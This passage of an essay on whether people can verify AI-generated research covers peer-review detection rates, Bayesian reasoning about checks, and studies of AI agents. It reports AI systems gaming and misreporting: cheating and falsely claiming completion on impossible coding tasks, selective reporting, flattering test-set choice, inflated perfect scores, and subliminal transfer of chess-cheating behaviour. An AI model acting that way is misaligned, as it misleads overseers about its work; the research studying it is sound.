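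In the natural sciences, checks take longer and are harder to interpret. Bisht and colleagues' main example is solid electrolytes, which are closely related to the materials in the imagined battery laboratory. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone has to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence.

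Interpreting results often depends on knowledge that nobody writes down. According to Bisht and colleagues, some conductivity measurements reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material, and experienced researchers know which ones to distrust. A newcomer could measure recipe 31 carefully and still accept a wrong number.

Robots don't remove this difficulty. A robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026).

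Checkers can also reject results that are right. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a crystal pattern that the accepted theory of periodic crystals ruled out. Bisht and colleagues write that other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years. Some crystals turned out to be ordered without being periodic, and Shechtman won a Nobel Prize 29 years after his discovery. An overseer who could only accept or reject the finding might well have rejected it.

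Computer experiments, including most AI research, should be easier to check because other people can rerun them, but those people often lack the materials to do so. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. Methods for checking that results were new were also reported for only 38%. Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using the results of one round to choose the next. Only one of the nine had an outside check built into the loop, and that system predates large language models.

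The sample is small, and the two people who coded it agreed less about novelty checks than about what each system had released. Developers could easily fix part of the problem, since publishing a seed takes almost no effort. The figures therefore show how little people can check at present, and people may be able to check much more if developers release more.

### Work that neither proof nor experiment can settle

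In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they mainly check whether a precise measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In "normal science", which for him includes biology, physics and mathematics, they check whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is right. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can't rely on experiments or formal methods, so they can only evaluate ideas by thinking about them.

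Carlsmith believes people have a good record of evaluating normal science, because they can regularly correct their mistakes using experiments and mathematics. He sees slower progress where such feedback is scarce. For example, neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. He thinks humanity's record is much weaker in conceptual research, where consensus is rare.

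His classes are useful, but "number go up" is easy to check only in a narrow sense. Anyone can see whether the number went up, but whether it measures what people care about is often a conceptual question. A model's score on a test of honesty could rise because the model had become more honest or because it had learned to recognise the test. Mathematicians face the same problem with specifications, except that with a metric there may be no exact statement of the goal to compare it with.

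Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) classify tasks in a similar way in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They define a *crisp task* as one with clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment. A *fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about it.

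A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Hardly anyone could define exactly what makes something a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. In the nineteenth century, for instance, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

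Physics recovered because later work exposed the mistake. Alignment researchers who wrongly judge an AI system safe may not find out until after they deploy it. They can't safely give a system the chance to do serious harm to see what it does, so they have to test it in artificial settings, or test weaker systems, and judge how well the results predict what the system would do in real use.

Reviewers also have to combine many pieces of evidence. Suppose ten papers each give a sound reason to think that a new AI system is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten reasons may fail. Someone who reviewed the papers separately could approve each of them and still be far too confident that the system is safe.

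Even crisp tasks can contain fuzzy ones. Testing an AI system for bad behaviour, which may look like routine programming, requires choosing which behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the system does. An AI agent that runs the test makes many of these choices, and they affect how useful the results are.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest that people may be unable to evaluate some AI arguments. An argument might use concepts that people don't have, or rely on patterns that an AI system has learned from more data than anyone could study. Reviewers couldn't find the errors in such an argument, however long they spent on it. Dividing it into smaller parts might not help. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they split it into small tasks and listened to AI systems debate it. Experts might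 be in the same position if AI research became good enough.

For now this is a conjecture. No human had managed to refute ETH, yet O'Donnell and Kintali could explain the refutation more simply within days. Carlsmith also points out that the first automated researchers he wants to build need only match the best human experts, whose work is easier for other people to evaluate. He hopes they could do a lot of experimental alignment research, including on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. The plan is reasonable, but people would still have to judge whether a method that performs well on questions with known answers also works on questions without them.

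### How many errors reviewers find

All these arguments assume that reviewers find most of the errors they are able to find. Medical journals have tested this by planting errors in papers. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to how many weaknesses they found.

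Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. They sent each reviewer three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors, or about 29%. Some then received training, in person or from a self-study package, but it had only a small effect.

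These figures may make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has enough reason to reject a paper and may not look for a third. In Schroter and colleagues' trial, the reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than the others. But a real paper may have only one serious flaw. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding it, all three would miss it about 36% of the time.

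AI reviewers could help because they don't get tired and can reread a paper many times, but they did poorly in an early test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son et al., 2025) collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them, and only about 6% of the problems it reported were known errors. Models have improved greatly since then, so this is a poor guide to what they can find now. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, still warns that automated reviews can read well while being too lenient or open to manipulation.

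Kong and colleagues also describe a system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. At Leike's estimate of 12 hours of reviewing per paper, people would need 1,200 hours to review them. Reviewing may still be easier than writing in that it takes less skill. But once a machine does the writing, reviewing a paper takes longer than writing it, even though a human author would have needed 1,000 hours.

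## What does a passed check show, and does it depend on who proposed the idea?

Reviewers who find under a third of the major errors in papers still provide some evidence when they approve one. How much evidence a pass provides depends on three numbers. The *true-pass rate* is the share of true proposals that a check accepts, and the *false-pass rate* is the share of wrong proposals that it accepts. The *prior* is the share of unchecked proposals that are true, so it depends on who or what generates them.

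Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the share of passed ideas that are true:

(prior × true-pass rate) / (prior × true-pass rate + (1 − prior) × false-pass rate)

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are true, and a check accepts 80% of the true ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The check passes 80 true proposals and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 64% of the proposals that pass are true. If only 10 of the 1,000 proposals are true, the same check passes 8 true ones and about 50 wrong ones, and the share that are true falls to about 14%.

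Knowing everything about the check therefore isn't enough to work out how likely a passed idea is to be true if you know nothing about the generator. Nobody knows what fraction of the theories scientists propose are true (Barnes, 2022, *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*), but a laboratory could estimate the fraction for its own proposals by testing a random sample of them more thoroughly. It wouldn't need this estimate if its check never accepted a wrong proposal, because every idea that passed would then be true whatever the fraction. That is why mathematicians could ignore where the hint behind the knot theorem came from.

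### Does the generator's record apply to a single idea?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to this use of priors. In *Severe Testing* (2026), she argues that data support a claim only to the extent that it has passed a *severe* test, one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Severity measures how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is.

*Comedy hour at the Bayesian (epistemology) retreat* (2014) recounts her debate with another philosopher, Peter Achinstein, which centered on an imaginary student called Isaac. Isaac gets test scores that students who are ready for college almost always get, and that other students get only 5% of the time. But he comes from Fewready Town, where one student in a thousand is ready, so by Bayes' rule the chance that he is ready is only about 2%.

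Mayo replies that this treats a fact about the town as a fact about Isaac. If he had come from a town where most students are ready, the same scores would count as strong evidence that he was ready, so students from Fewready Town would have to score higher to get the same verdict. In *TragiComedy hour* (2016), she likewise argues that if half the scientific hypotheses in a pool are true, it doesn't follow that a particular one has a 50% chance of being true. In *A Poor Prognosis for the Diagnostic Screening Critique of Statistical Tests* (2017), Mayo and Morey conclude that such base rates are irrelevant to evaluating statistical tests.

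Spanos (2019), in *Statistical Inferences vs. Probabilistic Deductions*, adds that manufacturers measure a medical test's error rates on samples they already know to be positive or negative, and that nobody can calibrate a statistical test this way. But the trials that planted errors in papers come close to calibrating peer review this way.

One reader of Mayo's 2014 post asked whether a tuberculosis test result should mean the same thing for a patient from a place where the disease is common as for one from a place where it is rare. Mayo answered that people can classify a patient in many ways and get very different answers. That is true, but doctors still have to choose a classification, and ignoring the disease's frequency would lead them to treat many healthy people.

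Mayo's objection is a good reason not to dismiss a particular idea because of its source. If chemists can examine recipe 31 more closely, they should do that instead of looking up how often the AI system has been right. But overseers also have to decide whether to rely on hundreds of accepted ideas that nobody will examine again. Mayo allows people to use the town's rate for questions about randomly selected students, and the overseers have a question of this kind. If only 14% of the accepted recipes work, the laboratory needs a better check, whatever anyone concludes about recipe 31.

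### When the generator learns what passes

The false-pass rate also depends on the generator. It is an average over the wrong proposals that generator makes, and some mistakes are easier to catch than others. If a generator's mistakes are mostly subtle, the same reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that people will find errors in AI research harder to spot. Two concern the kinds of mistake AI systems make, and one of these is *optimisation pressure*. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which rewards research for looking right to the people who judge it. The mistakes that remain after training are therefore the ones those people miss.

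The other is that AI systems may make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an AI agent might write a test of whether a model schemes against its developers and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they could detect a test from details that no reviewer would check.

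Bowkis and colleagues haven't measured how often reviewers miss such errors. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing 29% of the time, but they say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, and reviewers can learn to look for an unfamiliar mistake once someone has found it. The argument is strongest for work that reviewers are bad at judging, because their approval is then the weakest evidence that the work is correct.

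The effect could be large. Suppose training raises the false-pass rate from 5% to 30%, while one proposal in ten is still true. Out of 1,000 proposals, the check passes 80 of the 100 true ones and 270 of the 900 false ones, so the share of passed proposals that are true falls from 64% to about 23%.

The laboratory could easily mistake this for progress, because its acceptance rate would rise from 12.5% to 35%. If the staff still believed that only 5% of wrong proposals passed the check, they would calculate that 40% of all the AI system's proposals and 91% of the accepted ones were true.

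### Many tries and one report

An AI system that has learned nothing about a check can still get a wrong idea accepted by trying often enough. If the check accepts 5% of wrong ideas and the system tries twenty, each passing or failing independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A checker can allow for this if they see all twenty ideas, but not if they see only the one that passed.

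*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) points out that AI agents let data analysts do this kind of search with little time or effort. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for a compelling finding. A single test at the usual threshold should find an effect in such data 5% of the time. The agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. Someone reporting the best of several independent tests would need to run about 15 to reach the lower rate and 76 to reach the higher one.

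The agents needn't have intended to mislead anyone. An agent that looks at the data, tries a few analyses and settles on one has used the data to choose what to test. Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses, but this didn't work, because the data had also influenced which analyses they counted. Rerunning the final code wouldn't reveal the problem, because the code can be correct even when the result is misleading.

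As a remedy, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on subsamples of the data with the same instructions and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. They then calculate λ, which is how often the agent chooses that analysis when the result looks at least as strong as the original, divided by how often it chooses it overall. If λ is above 1, the result influenced the choice.

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one, so a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06 if λ is 2. In simulations, the correction lowered the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

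Given data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. A p-value of 0.03 from GPT-6.1-Sol would therefore be weaker evidence than the same p-value from Claude Sonnet 5.5, even though both had the same data.

A checker can apply the correction without understanding how the agent reached its choice, but needs access to the agent, its exact instructions and many extra runs. Someone who receives only the finished analysis has none of these. The correction also doesn't cover cases where a person reads the results and keeps rewriting the instructions.

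Agents can also adjust their conclusions after the calculations. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes an experiment in which instructions to confirm a hypothesis changed one agent's conclusions much more than its estimates. In one run, after calculating 18 effects, it decided that 16 in the expected direction were enough to count as support. A second agent barely changed its conclusions, but in 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, it counted the hypothesis as supported if *either* of two estimates was significant, which gave the hypothesis two chances to pass.

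When an agent searches until it finds something impressive, the finding hasn't passed a severe test in Mayo's sense, because the search would probably have found something even if there were no effect.

Many Bayesians disagree, because they accept the *likelihood principle*. It holds that the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. On this view, it doesn't matter whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data.

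Mayo rejects the prior but insists on knowing how someone selected the claim. These Bayesians disregard the selection, but they need a prior, which should usually be low for a hypothesis that an AI system picked out of thousands only because it fitted the data. On both views, a checker needs to know something about where an idea came from.

### Predicting evidence and fitting it

Philosophers have long argued about whether evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if the hypothesis predicted it than if someone built the hypothesis to fit it. *Predictivism* is the view that it does. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Huygens as a predictivist, even though Huygens's method allowed a proposition to come from a guess. John Stuart Mill, however, thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", according to the Stanford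 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018).

Maher defends predictivism with an example. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another predicts all 100 results in advance, also ending in heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both people now have the same theory and the same evidence for it, yet the second person's prediction about the last toss seems far more credible. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person almost certainly has a reliable method, while the first has given no sign of having one.

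The usual reply is that an idea's history matters only as evidence about something else, such as how demanding the test was. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for proposing it, and that this reason is what strengthens the hypothesis. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that it matters in itself whether the theory or the evidence came first.

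The philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. Annie may have *overfitted*, meaning her theory matches random noise along with the real pattern. But if the two theories are identical, or if other people can directly compare how well each balances fit against simplicity, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't.

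Fitting a claim to the data isn't always a fault either. In Mayo's example, someone calculates a class's average SAT score and then claims that this is the class's average. The claim comes from the data, but it couldn't have fitted the data if it were false.

The reply seems right, but it makes an idea's history redundant only if the checker can learn the same things another way. Hitchcock and Sober accept that Penny's successful predictions can be a reason to prefer her theory if people don't know what Penny and Annie proposed or how they built their theories. In checking-only oversight, people can read the theory, but they may not know whether the AI system had seen the test data or how many alternatives it had discarded, both of which affect how hard the test was to pass.

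A laboratory can avoid part of the problem by testing every idea on new data that the AI system couldn't have seen. The system's predictions would then be real predictions, although the number of ideas it had tried would still matter.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An idea can also pass because the check covered only part of it. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave AI agents a simulated detector in ice that records when particles of light arrive, and asked them to find a way to tell muons from electrons using the arrival times. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held up in the conditions it had presented as evidence, but the agent defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

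Three of these agents measured how much of the light arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event. When the particles passed 10 metres from the detector, the share averaged 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents wrongly attributed this difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst of light. Muons produce the sharper burst, with 37% of their light arriving within a nanosecond of the first flash, compared with 17% for electrons.

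The measure worked for a different reason. Electrons produced about eight times as much light, including a few very late arrivals. These made the event last longer, so most of the light fell within its first quarter. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both particles produced similarly small amounts of light.

Someone who tested the measure only at 10 metres would have accepted it, and that would have been fine for use at 10 metres. Eulig grants that testing results is often enough when people will use a method in the conditions they tested. But scientists also use explanations to predict what will happen in new conditions, and this one would have misled them.

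Eulig suggests using the agent's explanation to predict what would happen under conditions the agent didn't rely on, and then testing the prediction. This exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required a measure Eulig already knew was sound, which researchers wouldn't have for a new discovery. Eulig also designed both checks after classifying the runs, so we don't know how well they would work on new cases. The study used one simulation and models that are now old. No human physicists attempted the task, so we can't tell from this study whether people would make this mistake less often.

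### How false results build up

Errors that survive a check do more damage when later work builds on them. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse a mathematical model of an AI system that generates ideas, checks them, keeps those that pass and trains on them. They prove that if the check keeps passing the same share of wrong ideas and new true ideas become rare enough, the system will accept wrong ideas faster than new true ones, unless it proposes fewer wrong ones.

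Let M be the chance that the next idea is both true and new, U the chance that it is wrong, r the true-pass rate and δ the false-pass rate. The remaining ideas are true but already known. As long as the system seldom finds the same new idea twice in one batch,

wrong ideas accepted per new true idea ≈ δU / (rM)

Suppose the check passes 5% of wrong ideas (δ) and 80% of true ones (r), and half of all ideas are wrong. When one idea in ten is true and new, the system accepts about one wrong idea for every three new true ones. If the easy discoveries run out and only one idea in a hundred is true and new, it accepts about three wrong ideas for every new true one, even though the check is as good as before. To keep wrong ideas to a tenth of what the system adds, the false-pass rate would have to be about 1.8% at first and 0.18% later.

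If the system is retrained on a wrong idea that passed the check, it may propose that idea more often. Avestimehr and colleagues show that tying each new version of the system to a fixed starting point limits how far its proposals can drift, but doing so doesn't remove the wrong ideas it has already accepted.

Real research could escape the trap if the AI system became better at avoiding wrong ideas as it learned, or if a new instrument or concept opened up a field full of easy discoveries, a possibility the model leaves out. Formal mathematics largely escapes the trap because a proof assistant's false-pass rate is effectively zero for the statement it checks. Laboratories that test materials or drugs have no such check, so they would need to make their tests stricter as discoveries became rarer.

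## What is lost when nobody can see how an idea arose?

Reviewers can check an AI system's result more strictly by also examining how the system reached it. Oversight that checks only the result rules this out, so people who rely on it may miss errors that a record of the work would have exposed.

### Faults that don't show in the finished paper

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much such a record helps. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results. They invented a task to make sure that neither system had seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a method for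 predicting the label.

The researchers looked for four faults: choosing test sets that make the method look better than it is, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and trying many versions but reporting only the one that did best on the test data.

The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory were both prone to selective reporting. Luo and colleagues ranked five versions of each project by their scores before the final test, then swapped the test scores so that the lowest-ranked version had the best one. After the swap, the AI Scientist v2 picked that version 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%.

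The systems also chose test sets for poor reasons. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each of 20 test sets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used only part of the data or made up their own data, and didn't always mention this in the resulting paper. In these runs the researchers deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a properly tested method should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in 3 of 20 runs.

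To test whether an auditor could catch the faults, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right half the time. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone, and then from the paper plus the code and the logs, which record the steps the system took.

| Fault | Right verdicts, paper alone | Right verdicts, with logs and code |
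|---|---|---|
| Flattering test sets | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

When the auditor saw only the paper, it passed 56% of the sound projects and 53% of the faulty ones, so a pass barely helped to tell them apart. When it had the logs and code, it passed 70% of the sound projects and 22% of the faulty ones. If half of all projects are faulty, access to the logs and code raises the share of passed projects that are sound from 51% to 76%.

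A human expert or a newer model might do better with the paper alone. Also, because leaks and misused measures were rare or absent in the real projects, Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand and edited the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But even an excellent reader can't tell from a paper which runs its author left out.

Testing the method on fresh data could sometimes replace a record of how the idea arose. This works less well when the system has chosen test sets that make the method look good, because the checker would have to redo part of the research by running the method on the test sets the system skipped.

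Logs and code don't make the AI model itself easier to understand. But the history of the experiments helped the auditor, and a laboratory can record that history without understanding the model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some influences on a piece of work are invisible even to someone who reads all of it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which an AI model picks up a trait from another model by training on its output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait.

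*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the *teacher*, that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and trained another copy of the same model, the *student*, on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a filter on the format alone removed between 23% and 38% of the number data. Teachers that the team had trained to behave badly also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

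Gisler and colleagues tried the same thing with ordinary sentences. Their teacher model favored a particular animal and paraphrased sentences about other subjects, such as microscopes. An AI judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. When a second judge rescored a sample, it rejected only about 2% of what the first had accepted.

Students of the dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a teacher with no stated preference. The difference was 11 points for eagles, much smaller for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. For dolphins, it was still 18 points when the dolphin-loving teacher had paraphrased insults to dolphins.

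A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. A model's behaviour depends on its *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training the teacher to have the trait changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each parameter affects the output. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

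Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, so the student's parameters don't move away from the teacher's, whatever the input was about. This doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the trait. The calculation also fits the badly behaved teachers better than the owl-loving one, because an instruction to love owls doesn't change the teacher's parameters. The calculation doesn't hold if the two models start with different parameters, because J then differs between them.

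In most experiments, a shared starting point, or *base*, has mattered. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues note in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the love of owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that preferences for cats, dogs and tigers didn't pass between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

Transfer can happen without a shared base, though. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it between small models that differed in their starting parameters, training data, size or design, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain among them was 35 points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed,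 only 19% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, and the median gain was 0.8 points. In another kind of training, where the teacher scores text that the student writes, models with a shared base had no consistent advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the student's opening instructions. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the instructions from its training and 13% without them, close to the original model's 9%. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the parameters of a small model.

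Models can pass on behaviour this way, as well as preferences. Dubiński and colleagues trained student models on number sequences from a teacher model they had steered to cheat at chess. The students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. There may be defences, since *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer of traits without making the student worse at its task.

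Subliminal learning is a counterexample to the claim that only an output's content matters, if "content" means what a competent reader can find in it. Two sets of paraphrases can have the same meaning and satisfy the same judges, yet only one of them makes a model trained on it prefer dolphins. The text still carries the trait, in patterns that readers overlook, so two identical texts would have the same effect on a model trained on them, whoever wrote them.

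Tang and colleagues identified one such pattern. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at about the same frequencies, their Pythia models still showed 40% to 92% of the effect. A checker who knew to count how often each number appeared might have noticed the pattern. One who didn't know what to look for could instead find out where the data came from and test the model that produced it, which Gisler and colleagues suggest may still work.

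Little of this applies to a person who reads a research idea. The trait passes by changing a model's parameters, and hidden patterns in the wording of recipe 31 can't change how well the electrolyte conducts. The risk is greater when the proposal is training data, as it can be in AI research, or when a laboratory trains its next AI system on the recipes its chemists accepted. The chemists could judge every recipe correctly and still pass on a trait nobody had thought to look for. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments were about things like animals and chess, not research proposals.

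### Two disputes about where a discovery came from

People can argue about a proof's origin even when it passes its check, as they did over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems. They used *smooth forcing*, in which mathematicians apply a smooth outside force to an idealised fluid and ask whether its speed can become infinite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed this approach in Madrid. Buckmaster says that by August 15 he and Alpöge had used it to show that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction, can break down.

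Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else using this approach, so learning that OpenAI's proof also involved a force was "a bright red flag" to him. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. He wrote that he hadn't seen OpenAI's proof, didn't know whether the company had used his data and wasn't accusing anyone. He has called for an independent investigation.

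OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. On September 1, staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They set a new internal model to work on all the open problems. Groups of agents received different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the two official versions that allow an outside force.

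About 100 agents then solved a version of the Euler problem that has no outside force. Staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas from group to group. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before the pair released it.

The two sides disagree about how similar the proofs are. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as writing that "the approaches appear to be different". Buckmaster disputes this. According to Scientific American, the OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck said the company's model used a totally different method to solve the Euler problem, but its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's.

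OpenAI also conceded in its announcement that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the last two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Both statements could be true, because the denial covers only those two months. They include the pair's breakthrough in August, but the pair had been working on the project for most of a year.

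Lean's result on the proof doesn't help with any of this, because it would be the same whether the agents had come up with the method themselves or the model had learned it from someone's drafts. OpenAI says the rumour affected which problems the company chose to work on, and nobody could discover that by reading the proof either.

Anthropic faced a similar dispute. In September 2026 the company said that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had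 guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

Credit for the theorem is a matter of fairness and has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. This is less clear for the enzyme system, because two teams that find the same thing corroborate each other less if one finding influenced the other. The origin of a discovery also affects what people can learn from it about AI. If people steered the search, or the method came from someone's drafts, the discovery is weaker evidence that an AI system can find such things alone, and people use that kind of evidence to decide how much research to delegate.

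Uncertainty about origins may also make researchers more secretive. Live Science quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that a mere rumour about someone's work can now trigger a massive AI effort to reach the result first, which gives people a reason to stop sharing promising ideas. The companies hold the prompts, logs and training data that could probably settle much of both disputes, though OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

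### Working out the reasons afterwards

People may also lose some of their understanding of the research. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned of *illusions of understanding* in AI-assisted science, where researchers believe they understand more than they do.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) describes how the origin of an idea might be lost. A researcher suggests a tentative idea, an AI model elaborates it, and the elaboration goes into the next prompt as if it were already established. After a long exchange, a published finding, the researcher's interpretation and the model's suggestion can merge into a single explanation, and nobody can tell which part came from where. The paper calls the checks that researchers still need to do on such material *verification debt*.

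They propose that researchers pause before important decisions. A researcher would state the exact claim, challenge it, look for hidden assumptions and rival explanations, check the evidence outside the conversation, and record a decision to accept, revise, reject or defer. In their imagined example, an AI system designs a robot controller that beats the existing one in simulation. During the pause, the team realises that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with real measurements, and that they tuned the existing controller less carefully than the new one.

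Celik and Al-Hashimi haven't tested whether pausing helps, and much of their evidence for the problem is indirect. For instance, they cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that confidence caused the lower effort.

Mathematics provides clearer evidence that people can check an idea long before they understand it. In November 2026, a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with major consequences for the study of prime numbers, arrived as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Celik and Al-Hashimi write that independent researchers reported within hours that the code compiles, but that understanding it may take years.

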